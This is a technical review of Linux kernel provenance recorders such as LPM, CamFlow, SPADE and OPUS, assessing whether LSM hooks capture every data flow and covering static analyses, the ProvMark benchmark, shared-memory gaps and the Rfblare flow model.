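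TAHOE recognizes a kernel operation by the changes the operation makes to data structures. For example, a function that sets an inode's size to zero and lowers its link count is removing a directory. Ganapathy and colleagues wrote roughly 100 such rules by hand, covering files and sockets.

Ganapathy and colleagues compared TAHOE's output with the existing hook placement in Linux 2.4.21, for 38 of SELinux's 149 hooks. TAHOE inserted an extra hook at 17 of the 52 locations where these hooks appear. It also omitted five hooks, one of which turned out not to authorize anything. They used the existing placement as their benchmark, writing that "we believe that it is bug-free", and so attributed the extra hooks to imprecise rules. Because the experiment assumed that the existing placement was correct, it could not verify that placement.

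The comparison does offer some indirect support, because TAHOE's own analysis of which functions to protect with file and socket hooks matched the choices of LSM's developers in all but one case. Ganapathy and colleagues suggest that the same method could be used to check an existing placement for errors, but they did not do this.

### Whether "formally verified" is accurate

| Analysis | Linux version | Scope | Result |
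|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.4.9 | four subsystems, without running the code | 524 possible errors, 126 after exclusions, one shown to be exploitable |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2.4.16 | mainly the file system, while running | four kinds of gap, three of them fixed |
| Ganapathy and colleagues | 2.4.21 | 38 file and socket hooks | close agreement with a placement assumed to be correct |

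Formal verification normally means a proof that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. Of the two papers that Bates and colleagues cite for formal verification, the one by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to this. Their tool has a formal basis, and a run without errors would have been strong evidence for the subsystems they covered. They also say they were able to "verify complete mediation" of operations on key data structures, so the claim did not originate with Bates and colleagues. But many errors remained after the exclusions, and Zhang and colleagues had not fully examined those on paths that the kernel itself initiates. The other paper reports tests on a running kernel, which cannot establish anything about code that did not run.

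"Formally verified" is therefore too strong. The analyses are good evidence that LSM's developers had placed most hooks correctly and were willing to fix mistakes. In 2014, Bates and colleagues described the evidence more cautiously, citing a decade of community review. They wrote that LPM could observe all accesses to kernel objects "provided that they are of a security-sensitive nature".

A further problem is that all three analyses examined versions of Linux 2.4 to which LSM was an add-on, whereas LPM was built on 2.6.32, from a series that included LSM in the standard kernel. Hook placement had changed even within the 2.4 series. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, counted 216 hook calls in version 2.4.16, and Ganapathy and colleagues counted 248 in version 2.4.21.

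Jaeger and colleagues warned in 2002 that kernel changes could invalidate the hook placement, because new code might reach a sensitive operation without passing a hook. They proposed that kernel developers repeat the CQUAL analysis with each build, which would add about ten minutes, and send any new errors to the LSM developers. Bates and colleagues do not report repeating any of the analyses on their own kernel. The older results make it plausible that the most common file operations in 2.6.32 had hooks, but they do not cover code written since then, and researchers later found system calls that can move data without passing any hook.

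### From access control to provenance

Even if the hooks were placed perfectly for access control on the kernel that LPM uses, they would not necessarily mark every movement of data, because one access check can allow a whole series of operations. When a program crashes, for example, the kernel can write the program's memory to a file called a core dump. Zhang and colleagues found that a hook runs when the kernel creates this file but not when it writes the contents. One check may be enough for access control, but it leaves a provenance record only of the file's creation. An investigator would have to know how core dumps work to infer that the process's memory, possibly including passwords, was copied into the file.

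The CQUAL check also accepts any hook on the right object, even one that authorizes a different operation. If a function called the hook for changing a file's settings and then read the file's contents, the file would count as `checked` and CQUAL would report no error. A provenance module at that hook would record a change of settings and miss the read. Zhang and colleagues use the term "complete authorization" for the stronger property that each operation has all the authorizations it needs. They explain how to check for it with a separate qualifier for each kind of hook, but the errors they report come from the weaker check.

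Their list of safe functions raises a similar difficulty. For networking, the list has three functions that handle packet buffers, including one that inserts a buffer into a queue. Excluding the safe functions reduced the networking errors from 431 to 73. Ignoring these functions makes sense for access control, since rearranging buffers inside the kernel gives nobody new access. But an analysis for provenance would need a separate reason to ignore them, because data also moves between containers when a packet enters a queue.

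Bates and colleagues' own design includes a case where security and provenance need different hooks. LPM has one hook with no counterpart in LSM, Hi-Fi's `socket_post_recvmsg`. In 2014 they reasoned that LSM lacks this hook because packet order matters for provenance but is not security-sensitive. They expected that other such operations might come to light, so they designed LPM to let developers add hooks for them. This is sensible, but it means that the LSM hooks are a starting point for provenance, and somebody still has to show that the resulting set is sufficient.

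### What LPM leaves out or over-approximates

LPM does not record refused requests. Bates and colleagues argue that a refused request processes no data and so belongs in a different log, such as SELinux's log of its own denials. The exclusion fits their definition of provenance.

Data can also move inside a program, where the kernel cannot observe it. When a user copies text from one window and pastes it into another, the text passes through the display server, Xorg. The kernel can observe the server exchanging data with both programs, but not which text the user copied. LPM therefore over-approximates by treating every file opened for reading as a possible source of the paste buffer.

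The same thing happens with `mogrify`, which converts images in batches. If it converts `a.png` and `b.png` to JPEG files in one run, LPM has to record that both new files depend on both originals. A data-loss filter that relied on this record would block `b.jpg` even if only `a.png` was sensitive.

To obtain more precise dependencies, Bates and colleagues modified the image program to report which output came from which input. Before accepting a report, LPM's recorder checks a cryptographic hash of the program file to confirm that nobody has altered it. The check covers the program only as it was when it started, so an intruder who takes control of it later can send false reports that the recorder will accept.

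LPM cannot observe timing and cache channels. Suppose one process holds a secret key and another can send it over the network. The first can fill part of the processor's cache to send a 1 and leave it alone to send a 0, while the second measures how long its own memory accesses take. The key passes between them without any operation on a file, socket or other kernel object, so no hook runs. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that many other security mechanisms share it. Their definition of completeness covers only controlled data types, so a record can be complete under it even when two cooperating programs pass data that LPM does not record.

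### The cost of recording

Bates and colleagues measured Provmon on a server with two quad-core processors and 12 GB of memory.

| Workload | Without LPM | With Provmon | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the kernel | 598 s | 614 s | 2.7% |
| Postmark, a simulated mail server | 25 s | 27 s | 7.5% |
| BLAST, searches of biological sequences | 376 s | 390 s | 4.8% |

The paper reports an overhead of 4.8% for BLAST, but the times it gives imply 3.7%, and it does not explain the difference. PASS's previously reported overheads on the first two workloads were 15.6% and 11.5%. LPM's hooks added less than 1% when no module was active.

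Some operations slowed down much more. Asking for a file's attributes took 78% longer, though this added only a little over a microsecond. The kernel checks permission on each directory in the path, and Provmon recorded three of these checks every time.

Storage is a larger burden. Compiling the kernel took about ten minutes and produced 3.7 GB of raw provenance. Compression reduced this to 450 MB, but software cannot search the compressed form efficiently. As a searchable graph in memory, the provenance took up 1.6 GB and had about 6.5 million nodes. Finding all of a file's ancestors in this graph took at most 21 milliseconds, even for a file with 17,696 ancestors. Bates and colleagues caution that the graph of a machine in long use would be far larger.

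LPM slowed network traffic the most. It replaces Hi-Fi's unprotected packet labels with digital signatures, and the receiving host drops any packet whose signature is invalid. Signing every packet reduced throughput from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second. When Provmon signed only one packet in ten, throughput rose to about 1,600. An administrator can also use Hi-Fi's labels instead, which add almost no overhead but lack this protection.

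All these figures are for Provmon, whose predecessor Hi-Fi used only a small share of the hooks. A module that recorded events at every LPM hook would probably add more overhead, but Bates and colleagues did not measure one.

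## Two checks of coverage, static analysis and the ProvMark benchmark

The analyses behind LPM's completeness claim searched the kernel for missing access checks. A recorder needs something slightly different, a hook on every path that moves data, and Georget and colleagues tested for this directly. Their test was meant for flow trackers (KBlare, Laminar and Weir, which runs on Android), but these depend on LSM's hooks in the same way as Hi-Fi and LPM.

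A hook lets a recorder write an edge, but the recorder may not write it. In *ProvMark*, Chan, Pasquier and colleagues (2019) ran small programs under three recorders and examined the resulting graphs to see whether the edge appeared.

### Paths that move data without a hook

The static analysis assumes that every flow between containers needs at least one system call. Georget, Jaume and colleagues call this assumption realistic in *Suivi de flux d’information correct sous Linux* (2017), because only the kernel can reach the hardware and the memory of every process. The assumption let them examine each system call separately.

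Most system calls have a similar structure. The kernel checks the arguments, takes locks, calls the LSM hooks, performs the operation, releases the locks and returns. If a check fails, it jumps ahead to the return. A path is one route through this code from entry to return. For a given system call, let:

- *F* be the set of paths that contain an instruction that moves data between containers;
- *H* be the set of paths that contain at least one LSM hook;
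- *I* be the set of paths that no real execution can take.

The suspicious paths, *P* = *F* \ *H*, are those that move data without passing through a hook. Complete mediation holds for the call if and only if every suspicious path is impossible, that is, *P* ⊆ *I*.

The definition needs *I* because code often tests the same condition twice. Suppose a call runs its hook only if the program asked for at least one byte, and later repeats that test before copying data. A diagram of the code contains a path that skips the hook at the first test and copies the data at the second. No execution can follow that path, because the number of bytes cannot be both zero and positive.

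Georget and colleagues wrote a plugin for the GCC compiler that searches for such paths in five steps:

1. GCC represents each system call as a graph. The nodes are instructions, and the edges lead to the instructions that can come next, with the condition for taking each branch.
2. The plugin reads annotations that mark the hooks and the function calls that move data. GCC copies the bodies of the relevant functions into the graph, so that it contains both.
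3. Starting from each instruction that moves data, the plugin traces the paths backwards until it reaches a hook or the start of the call. It discards the paths that reach a hook.
4. A loop would create infinitely many paths, so the plugin keeps one path without cycles to represent all those that differ only in how often they go round. It also drops what it knows about any variable that the loop changes, so the result holds for any number of rounds.
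5. The plugin follows each remaining path forwards and collects constraints from its assignments and branch conditions. Yices, a program that solves logical constraints, checks whether any values could satisfy them all. If none could, the path is impossible.

The French paper gives an example of the last step. A path stores the address of `y` in `x`, writes 3 to that address and takes a branch that requires `y < 2`. The constraints `y = 3` and `y < 2` contradict each other, so the path is impossible. If the path called a function between the assignment and the branch, that function might have changed `y` through its address, so the plugin would drop the constraint on `y` and treat the path as possible.

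This makes the analysis cautious. It can raise a false alarm about a path that no execution takes, but it should not dismiss a path that can be executed. The plugin runs after GCC has optimised the code, so it examines code close to what the processor will execute.

The annotations are the weak point, because nothing in the C language marks an instruction that moves data from one container to another. Software can find the hooks automatically, but to find these instructions Georget and colleagues relied on heuristics, such as where the kernel takes locks, where its checks end, and where it calls hardware-specific functions or calls a function through a pointer. Even for an ordinary file write the choice is debatable, since the flow could happen when the kernel copies the data into its memory cache, when it updates the file's size, or when the data reaches the disk. If an instruction that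 moves data was not annotated, the plugin would trace no paths from it, and the system call could pass despite a gap.

The property also accepts any hook on the path, as the main CQUAL check did. It does not require the hook to identify both the source and the destination of the data.

### Thirty-one of 38 calls passed

Georget and colleagues ran the analysis on Linux 4.3. They covered the system calls for communicating between processes, reading and writing files, and creating processes.

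| Group | Calls | Passed | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | 10 | 10 | none |
| Transfers through pipes | 3 | 0 | `tee` has no hook; `splice` has none for flows between two pipes; `vmsplice` has one possible path without a hook |
| Network | 8 | 6 | `recvmmsg` and `sendmmsg` each have one possible path without a hook |
| Creating processes and starting programs | 5 | 5 | none |
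| Message queues | 4 | 2 | `mq_timedsend` and `mq_timedreceive` have no hook |
| Process memory | 8 | 8 | none |

The 31 passes differ in strength. For 17 calls, every path that moves data contains a hook. For another 11, including all ten that read and write files, the graph had suspicious paths but the solver showed they were impossible. The remaining three are `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev`, which can access another process's memory. Some of their suspicious paths were possible, but the authors still passed the calls because they did not consider what happens on those paths to be an actual flow. The passes for `mmap` and `shmat` cover only the call that sets up the mapping or shared region, since later transfers through it need no system call.

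The missing hook in `tee` shows what these gaps mean for an investigator. This call duplicates the contents of one pipe into another without removing them from the first. Suppose process A reads a payroll file and writes it to pipe 1, a helper process calls `tee` to copy the data to pipe 2, and process B reads it there and sends it to another machine. The hooks report two separate chains:

`payroll.csv → A → pipe 1`

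`pipe 2 → B → socket`

A backward trace from the socket stops at pipe 2. An investigator might suspect a pipe that somebody read but nobody wrote to, but an intruder could avoid suspicion by first writing a few harmless bytes to it in the ordinary way.

The gap for message queues affects only Linux's POSIX queues, which have no hooks for sending or receiving. System V queues, which do much the same job, have both. Hi-Fi's two message-queue hooks must be the System V ones, because they came from LSM and all the hooks Hi-Fi added concern sockets. A process must open a POSIX queue before using it, and opening it triggers a file hook. A recorder could therefore log that two processes opened the same queue and assume that data flowed between them, but it could not log individual messages.

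Georget and colleagues conclude that LSM remains suitable for tracking flows, because only a small fraction of possible executions are problematic and developers can add the missing hooks. This is reassuring about accidental gaps, but less so about an intruder who can choose which calls to make. Georget pointed out to the kernel developers that a program could use a series of reads and writes to do anything that `splice`, `tee` and `vmsplice` do. Those calls can often do the work of reads and writes too, so a program can often avoid the hooks by replacing a recorded transfer with an unrecorded one.

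### What the results mean for LPM

The results do not directly refute the claim that LPM's hooks cover every flow, because LPM used Red Hat's 2.6.32 kernel and Georget and colleagues analysed a much later version. But at least some of the gaps are probably older than LPM. According to *Posix Message Queues* (2005), a message on a Red Hat mailing list, POSIX queues were not in the standard kernel when LSM was developed, so its designers did not consider them. Kernel developers had merged the queues by then, four years before Linux 2.6.32. Sending and receiving still had no hooks in version 4.3, so LPM's kernel almost certainly lacked them too, and LPM's one extra hook concerns sockets. The same reasoning applies to `tee` and `splice`, which Linux has had since 2006. `recvmmsg` and `sendmmsg` are newer, so the findings about them may not apply to LPM.

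The 2002 analyses that Bates and colleagues cite could not have detected any of this, because the calls did not exist yet. Bates and colleagues could answer that an LSM hook still precedes every security-sensitive operation, if opening the queue is sensitive and sending a message is not. Even then, it would not follow that LPM can collect complete provenance, because a provenance module could not distinguish a process that opened a queue and sent nothing from one that sent a thousand messages.

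### Why the hooks were missing

In July 2016 Laurent Georget proposed the missing hooks to the kernel's security developers and asked why they did not exist. *why are there no lsm hooks in the posix ipc apis* (2016), a question-and-answer page, reproduces part of the discussion. Stephen Smalley, a maintainer of SELinux, thought there were several reasons. The system calls were newer than LSM, so the original work on placing hooks had not included them. The kernel represents POSIX queues as files in a special file system, so the existing file checks already covered them in part. And once a process has passed the check to open a file, checking each read and write mainly lets an administrator revoke access by changing the policy. `splice` already repeated this check for ordinary files, but not for pipes.

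Georget replied that if security developers agreed with this, then they did not expect LSM to support information flow control. Smalley said he would not argue that in general, and that "it just hasn't been a major concern to date". He did not oppose new hooks, and mentioned similar problems with memory-mapped files and asynchronous input and output.

### The repair and its maintenance

A patch for the pipe calls (Georget, 2016) added one new hook for flows between two pipes, which served both `splice` and `tee`, and used LSM's existing file-permission hook in `vmsplice`. A second patch (Georget, 2016) added separate hooks for sending and receiving on POSIX queues. Reviewers asked whether the existing file-permission hook would be enough in both cases. They also pointed out that the patches lacked code the new hooks needed to work, and they did not want new hooks without a module that used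 them. Georget agreed to add an SELinux implementation and resubmit the series.

The patches do not appear to have reached the standard kernel, at least not in full. The kernel developers' patch tracker lists both as "New", not as accepted, but this is weak evidence alone because maintainers do not always update such labels. However, the CamFlow project distributed the changes separately for years afterwards, which it would not have needed to do if the standard kernel had included them all. CamFlow (2018) released a patch for Linux 4.14.10 that implements the changes suggested by Georget and colleagues. CamFlow (2021) released a version for Linux 5.15.4 on 23 November 2021 and described it as containing those changes "(and more)".

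Pasquier and colleagues argue that this patch gives CamFlow stronger guarantees than earlier provenance monitors. This seems right for Hi-Fi and LPM, because the patch closes specific gaps found through data flow analysis. They also make the broader claim that a small number of extra hooks made it possible "to properly intercept all information flows between kernel objects". But Georget and colleagues analysed 38 calls in one version of the kernel, relying on annotations they had placed by hand. They also describe a hook on every path as necessary but not sufficient, because hooks can still report concurrent flows in the wrong order.

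The patch needs continual maintenance because the kernel keeps changing. In *PeX*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019) counted 190 LSM hooks in Linux 4.18.5, somewhat more than LPM's kernel had. Georget and colleagues say others can repeat their analysis on any kernel version, and their results for Linux 4.3 show where to look first.

CamFlow's website describes it as an actively maintained academic project with limited resources, tested mostly in virtual machines. The project offers packages only for Fedora, so users of other systems have to build its kernel themselves. Since Linux 5.1 changed how security modules run together, anyone building the kernel also has to add CamFlow to the end of the list of active modules. If CamFlow is not on the list, the kernel does not load it and records no provenance, whatever hooks the kernel contains.

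### Isolating one system call

Linux has no complete formal model, so nobody can prove that a provenance graph matches what the system did. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed running one system call at a time to find out which nodes and edges it adds to the graph. Some members of the team had already tried this by hand in *Expressiveness Benchmarking for System-Level Provenance* (Chan, Gehani and colleagues, 2017), comparing the graphs of small test programs with that of a program that did nothing.

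Even a program that does nothing leaves many records, because the kernel has to create a process, load its code and libraries and end it again. Some calls also need others first. A program cannot close a file that it has not opened. ProvMark therefore compiles each test twice. To test `close`, the background program opens `test.txt` and ends, and the foreground program opens the file, closes it and ends. The difference between their graphs should be the record of `close`. ProvMark finds this difference in four stages:

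1. It runs each program several times under the chosen recorder.
2. It converts the resulting graphs to a common format, a list of logical facts about nodes, edges and their properties.
3. It looks for two runs of the same program whose graphs have the same shape. Formally, there must be a one-to-one matching of nodes and edges that preserves every label and the two ends of every edge. ProvMark then discards properties that differ between the two, such as timestamps and process numbers.
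4. It matches the background graph to a part of the foreground graph, choosing the match with the fewest differences in properties, and removes that part. What remains is the record of the system call.

If nothing remains, ProvMark reports the result as empty. Matching one graph to part of another can take exponentially long in the worst case, so ProvMark passes the problem to the logic solver clingo. For these small programs, the full set of tests took a few hours, which is short enough for developers to repeat them after changing a recorder, one of the intended uses.

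The third stage can hide incomplete capture that occurs only in some runs. The graphs from SPADE and CamFlow sometimes differed between runs, and the authors could not determine why CamFlow's did. ProvMark discards any graph that has no match among the other runs, then keeps the smallest matching pair from the rest. If a recorder captures an edge in nine runs out of ten, the test may show the edge as present or absent, but not as unreliable.

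### What the three recorders captured

Chan and colleagues tested 44 system calls on SPADE, OPUS and CamFlow, each of which gets its events from a different layer. SPADE, as configured for the tests, builds its graph from Linux audit logs. OPUS wraps C standard library functions, so it misses programs that do not load that library dynamically. CamFlow uses the LSM hooks, along with hooks for network packets. Chan and colleagues did not test Hi-Fi, which LPM had absorbed, or LPM, which was no longer maintained.

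| Outcome | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call recorded | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Not recorded in the default configuration | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Recorded only if the call changes a tracked state | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ProvMark could not isolate the call | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The totals are close, but the recorders missed different calls, and only 20 of the 44 were recorded by all three. An empty result does not always mean that the recorder missed something. ProvMark could not isolate `exit`, for example, because every program, including the background program, exits at the end.

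The most serious omission for tracing data is in OPUS, which by default does not record reads or writes. If a program reads `payroll.csv` and writes `notes.txt`, the graph shows that it opened both files, but not that it read one and wrote the other. OPUS mainly follows files and their versions. Its developers chose this default deliberately, and users can turn on the recording.

CamFlow's nine omissions look less serious. They are calls that create a pipe, a special file or a symbolic link, or that give a process a second descriptor for a file it has already opened. Most of these calls copy no data between containers, but creating a symbolic link can, because the link stores text, normally the path of another file. A process could store a password there instead, for another process to read. LSM has a hook for creating symbolic links, but CamFlow 0.4.5, the version tested, did not record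 the call.

SPADE's results depended partly on how the tests were written. By default, SPADE does not record `setresuid` and `setresgid` as calls, but it does detect changes to a process's user or group. It therefore recorded a change in the `setresuid` test, which switched to a different user, but recorded nothing for the `setresgid` test, which set the group to its existing value.

The table also counts some graphs with missing edges as recorded. `vfork` creates a child process and temporarily suspends the parent. Linux's audit subsystem reports a system call only when the call finishes, so SPADE receives records of the child's actions before the record of its creation. The resulting graph has a node for the child but no edge from its parent, so a backward trace from the child stops there. Chan and colleagues still list the result as "ok", with a note, because "ok" means that the recorder's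 developers considered the graph correct.

### A hook without an edge, and an edge without a standard hook

Of the seven calls for which Georget and colleagues found gaps, ProvMark tested only `tee`. CamFlow recorded it, but the other two systems did not. Chan and colleagues do not give a reason, but CamFlow's patch is the likely explanation, because `tee` had no hook in Linux 4.3 and the patch was meant to add one. If so, the result is independent evidence that one of the proposed repairs works. ProvMark provides no such evidence for the other repairs, because it did not test `splice`, `vmsplice`, network calls or message queues.

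A hook on the path is only one condition for an edge to appear. The module also has to run code at that hook, which CamFlow did not do for symbolic links. The administrator's settings must not exclude the event, and the software that builds the graph has to connect the event to the right nodes, which SPADE failed to do for `vfork`. Georget and colleagues tested the first condition on every path through the code of the calls they chose. ProvMark tests all the conditions together, but only on the path its test program takes.

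ProvMark has other limits. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Chan and colleagues mostly tested successful calls in common situations. In a separate example of a failed call, a user without permission tried to replace the password file by renaming another file. OPUS recorded the attempt, but SPADE and CamFlow did not. ProvMark also cannot handle programs whose parts run at the same time, so it would not detect the ordering error that can occur with `head file | wc`.

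Pasquier and colleagues address the same problem by analyzing the source code. For each LSM hook that CamFlow supports, their software derives a model of the nodes and edges that the hook can produce. It then identifies each system call's hooks and combines their models. People check these models by hand, and the project regenerates them automatically when the code changes. The models include every edge that a call might produce, so an actual run should produce only some of them. When Chan and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet compared the models automatically with recorded graphs. Such a comparison could reveal an edge that CamFlow should record but does not.

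### Filters and default settings

Provenance graphs grow quickly, and all three systems let users leave things out, so a missing edge may be deliberate. Chan and colleagues found that these settings do not always work as intended. One SPADE filter, meant to merge repeated reads or writes into a single edge, had no effect because it looked for property names that SPADE did not use. Turning off another setting to record `setresuid` and `setresgid` explicitly gave one property a random value, which left a disconnected piece in the test result. SPADE's developers fixed both bugs.

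CamFlow's settings can leave out far more activity than the gaps in LSM do. Chan and colleagues wrote that CamFlow captured all activity visible to LSM by default, but the sample configuration on the project's website sets `all=false`. With this setting, CamFlow records only the activity of objects the administrator selects, such as a program, a user or a network address. Recording the whole system from boot is also off by default.

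The sample configuration also excludes directories, character devices (such as terminals), environment variables and inodes of unknown type. It marks the `bash` shell as opaque, much as Hi-Fi does with its log handler. These omissions would remain if an administrator turned on whole-system capture but left the other lines unchanged.

CamFlow has two kinds of filter. One stops it from recording a given type of node or edge. The other lets it record them but stops it from extending its tracking through them. For example, an administrator might select one program and ask CamFlow to follow its data, but use the second kind of filter for pipes. If the program sends a file through a pipe to a program that nobody selected, the record can show the data entering the pipe but not what the receiving program did with it.

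Compression is also on by default. If a process reads a file three times, CamFlow writes one edge instead of three. That edge still records the flow from the file to the process, but the number and timing of the reads are lost. According to a warning on the website, a security audit may need these details.

To interpret a missing edge in a CamFlow graph, an auditor therefore needs the settings in force at the time. CamFlow can print a hash of its version and current capture policy, which makes it easy to check that two machines use the same settings. The auditor cannot tell from the hash what those settings exclude, so a copy of the configuration is also needed.

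## Memory-mapped files, shared memory and the Rfblare proof

Adding hooks, as the CamFlow patch does, helps only if the kernel runs code each time data moves. Processes that share memory can exchange data with ordinary processor instructions, so there is no kernel code in which to place a hook. A provenance monitor has to infer these flows from the system calls that set up the sharing. Hi-Fi and CamFlow each have a rule for doing this. Georget and colleagues went further with Rfblare, a new version of the KBlare tracker, by proving that its method misses no flow in a formal model of the system.

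### Data that moves without a system call

An ordinary read passes a hook and copies data into the process's memory from the page cache, where the kernel keeps recently used parts of files. A process can also map the file with the system call `mmap`, which makes the cached pages themselves (blocks of memory, usually 4,096 bytes each) appear in the process's memory. The process then reads the file by reading those addresses, and can change the file by writing to them if the mapping is writable and shared. The call `munmap` removes the mapping.

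The processor carries out these accesses without involving the kernel. It looks up each address in a table that the kernel has filled in. The table gives the page's location and the kinds of access allowed. The kernel intervenes only when the table has no usable entry, typically the first time a process touches a page. Even then, the hook for reading a file does not run, a gap that Edwards and colleagues found in 2002.

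Shared memory uses the same mechanism. Two processes map the same file, usually a temporary one, and each can read what the other writes there. Linux also has an older interface, System V shared memory, with its own system calls and LSM hook. Pohly and colleagues treat the two identically because the kernel also implements System V shared memory as files in a temporary file system.

Georget and colleagues call this kind of flow continuous. One system call starts it and another stops it, and data may cross many times or not at all between the two calls.

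*A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) lists shared memory among the objects that recorders based on system calls, such as Forensix, PASS and SPADE, cannot capture, and presents Hi-Fi and its successors as the solution. The two approaches differ less on shared memory than this suggests, because both can log the call that attaches a segment but not the data that passes through it.

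### Logging only the attachment

Hi-Fi logs each mapping when a process creates it, along with the requested access (read, write or both). Pohly and colleagues argue that this preserves complete mediation if one assumes that data flows through the mapping whenever it can. A reader of the log has to apply that assumption, but Hi-Fi's entries do not fully show when a flow was possible.

None of Hi-Fi's hooks fires when a process unmaps a file or detaches a segment, so an investigator can't tell when the flow ended and has to assume that it continued until the process ended or started another program. The log can also misrepresent the access mode, because the system call `mprotect` can make a read-only mapping writable. LSM has a hook for this call, but Hi-Fi's list of hooks omits it. A process could open a file for reading and writing, map it read-only, make the mapping writable and then alter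 the file, and the log would show only a mapping for reading. To be safe, an investigator would have to treat a shared mapping as writable whenever the process had opened the file for writing.

Even an accurate record of attachments gives wrong answers to ordinary queries. Suppose processes A and B share a segment M:

| Time | What happens | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A attaches M | A attached to M |
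| 2 | B attaches M | B attached to M |
| 3 | A reads a payroll file | payroll → A |
| 4 | A copies the data into M | none |
| 5 | B copies the data out of M | none |
| 6 | B sends the data over the network | B → socket |

A backward trace from the socket reaches B, then M through the attachment at time 2, then A through the attachment at time 1. The trace follows only earlier causes, so from there it includes only data that A had received by time 1. It misses the payroll file, which A read at time 3. Version numbers do not help, because the attachment connects M to A's first version and the payroll file connects to a later one.

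A query could avoid the error by treating every attachment as a lasting link. Whenever it reached a process, it would have to find all the segments attached at that moment, then all the other processes attached to those segments, and so on. Pasquier and colleagues wrote in 2017 that queries on earlier systems either ignored shared memory or became significantly more complex because of it.

### CamFlow's rule

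CamFlow adds the missing edges during capture. Whenever a process receives data, for example by reading a file, CamFlow also records a flow from the process to each piece of memory it shares. Whenever a process sends data, CamFlow first records a flow from each piece of shared memory to the process. In the example, this adds `A → M` at time 3 and `M → B` at time 6:

`payroll → A → M → B → socket`

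The backward trace now reaches the payroll file. The rule works here because A cannot pass on the file's contents before reading them, and an edge added just before B sends covers anything B could have read from M by then.

CamFlow finds out what a process shares by going through the kernel data structure that describes the process's memory. In 2018 Pasquier and colleagues extended the method to threads, which run separately but use the same memory. CamFlow records each thread as a separate actor and treats the process's memory as shared among its threads. Pasquier and colleagues describe it as the first whole-system recorder to do this.

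As Pasquier and colleagues state the rule, it still leaves a gap when data crosses more than one segment. Suppose A shares segment M with B, and B shares a different segment, N, with C. A reads the payroll file, B copies the data from M to N without making a system call, and C sends it over the network. The rule produces two separate chains:

`payroll → A → M`

`N → C → socket`

Nothing connects M to N, because CamFlow adds edges for B only when B itself sends or receives something. If B wrote a line to a log file and then read some input, the rule would add `M → B` and later `B → N`, completing the chain. Most programs probably make both kinds of call often enough for this to happen, but an intruder who controls B could avoid making them.

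The settings can also remove these edges. The example policy that Pasquier and colleagues published in 2017 filters out the two shared-memory edge types, `sh_read` and `sh_write`. An administrator who copied that policy would lose the link between A and B again. Pasquier and colleagues warn that a record tailored in this way is no longer guaranteed to be complete, and they leave a formal evaluation of CamFlow's completeness to future work.

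### The race between hook and flow

Mappings add to a problem that already affects ordinary reads and writes. A hook runs before data moves, so hooks can fire in a different order from the flows, as with `head file | wc`. Placing LSM's checks inside the kernel prevents races in which a program changes a file name after the check, but it does not remove the delay between the hook and the movement of data. *UNICORN* (2020), which describes an intrusion detector built on CamFlow, credits this placement with eliminating race conditions, which is true only of the file-name races.

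Georget and colleagues exploited this delay on Android with two small applications. One writes a message to a pipe when the user presses a send button, and the other reads it when the user presses a receive button. If the user pressed send first, the tracker Weir followed the message correctly. If the user pressed receive first, the second application still received the text, but the label reached only the pipe.

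Laminar prevents the race by blocking all other reads and writes between the hook and the end of the call. One slow read from a network drive can then hold up every other read and write. On most systems, a process waiting on an empty pipe would also block the write it is waiting for. Laminar avoids this pipe problem because it requires programs to open pipes in a mode that never waits, a rule meant to close a covert channel (a hidden way of passing data). An alternative is to move the hooks closer to the point where data moves, but Georget and colleagues point out that this could conflict with the hooks' other uses.

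Another remedy, suggested by Hi-Fi's extra hook for sockets, is to log each send before it happens and each receipt after. If data passes through a queue, its send then always appears in the log before its receipt. Inside a process with several threads, however, reads must be logged before they happen and writes after. Suppose one thread is reading from a queue into memory while another is already writing that memory to a file. The data can arrive and go straight out to the file, but the log would list the write, recorded at its start, before the read, recorded at its end, and a trace would miss the connection. No single moment is right for every flow, so a monitor must record both when a flow could have begun and when it must have finished.

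### Flows with a beginning and an end

In their model, Georget and colleagues count the memory of a process as the container, not the process itself, because separate Linux processes can share all their memory. Each flow from a container *a* to a container *b* can have three kinds of event:

- **enable**: from now on, data may move from *a* to *b*;
- **execute**: data moves from *a* to *b*;
- **disable**: data can no longer move through this flow.

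A flow can execute only between its enable and disable events, and it may do so once, many times or not at all. The tracker observes the enable and disable events but never the execute events. For a file read, the hook enables the flow and the end of the system call disables it. For a mapping, the two events may be hours apart.

The paper's main example has five containers: a source file *src*, the memory of a sending process *se*, a pipe *p*, the memory of a receiving process *r* and a destination file *d*. The receiver starts to read the pipe before the sender has written to it, so the tracker observes *p → r* being enabled before *se → p*. The data moves in the opposite order, first into the pipe and then out.

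KBlare, Laminar and Weir copy the source's label to the destination when they observe an enable event. In this run, *r* receives the label of *p* before *p* receives the labels of *se* and *src*. When *r* writes to *d*, *d* therefore receives only the labels of *r* and *p*, even though its contents came from *src*.

### Computing every possible flow

Rfblare keeps track of which flows are open and works out everything they could carry. Let *n* count the events observed so far. The method uses three sets of pairs:

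- `Enabled(n)` contains (*a*, *b*) if a flow from *a* to *b* is open after event *n*.
- `Enabled*(n)` is the reflexive and transitive closure of `Enabled(n)`. It contains every pair (*a*, *b*) for which a chain of open flows leads from *a* to *b*, and it pairs each container with itself.
- `Flows(n)` contains (*a*, *b*) if data from *a* could have reached *b* by now.

For the first event, `Flows(1) = Enabled*(1)`. After that,

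`Flows(n) = Flows(n − 1) ⨾ Enabled*(n)`

The symbol ⨾ stands for composition. A pair (*a*, *c*) is in the result if, for some *b*, data could already have travelled from *a* to *b* and open flows now lead from *b* to *c*.

The table applies this to the example. It leaves out pairs that link a container to itself. A dash marks an event the tracker does not observe.

| *n* | Event | Open flows afterwards | Pairs added to `Flows` |
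|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enable *p → r* | *p → r* | (*p*, *r*) |
| 2 | enable *src → se* | *p → r*, *src → se* | (*src*, *se*) |
| – | execute *src → se* | | |
| 3 | disable *src → se* | *p → r* | none |
| 4 | enable *se → p* | *p → r*, *se → p* | (*se*, *p*), (*se*, *r*), (*src*, *p*), (*src*, *r*) |
| – | execute *se → p* | | |
| – | execute *p → r* | | |
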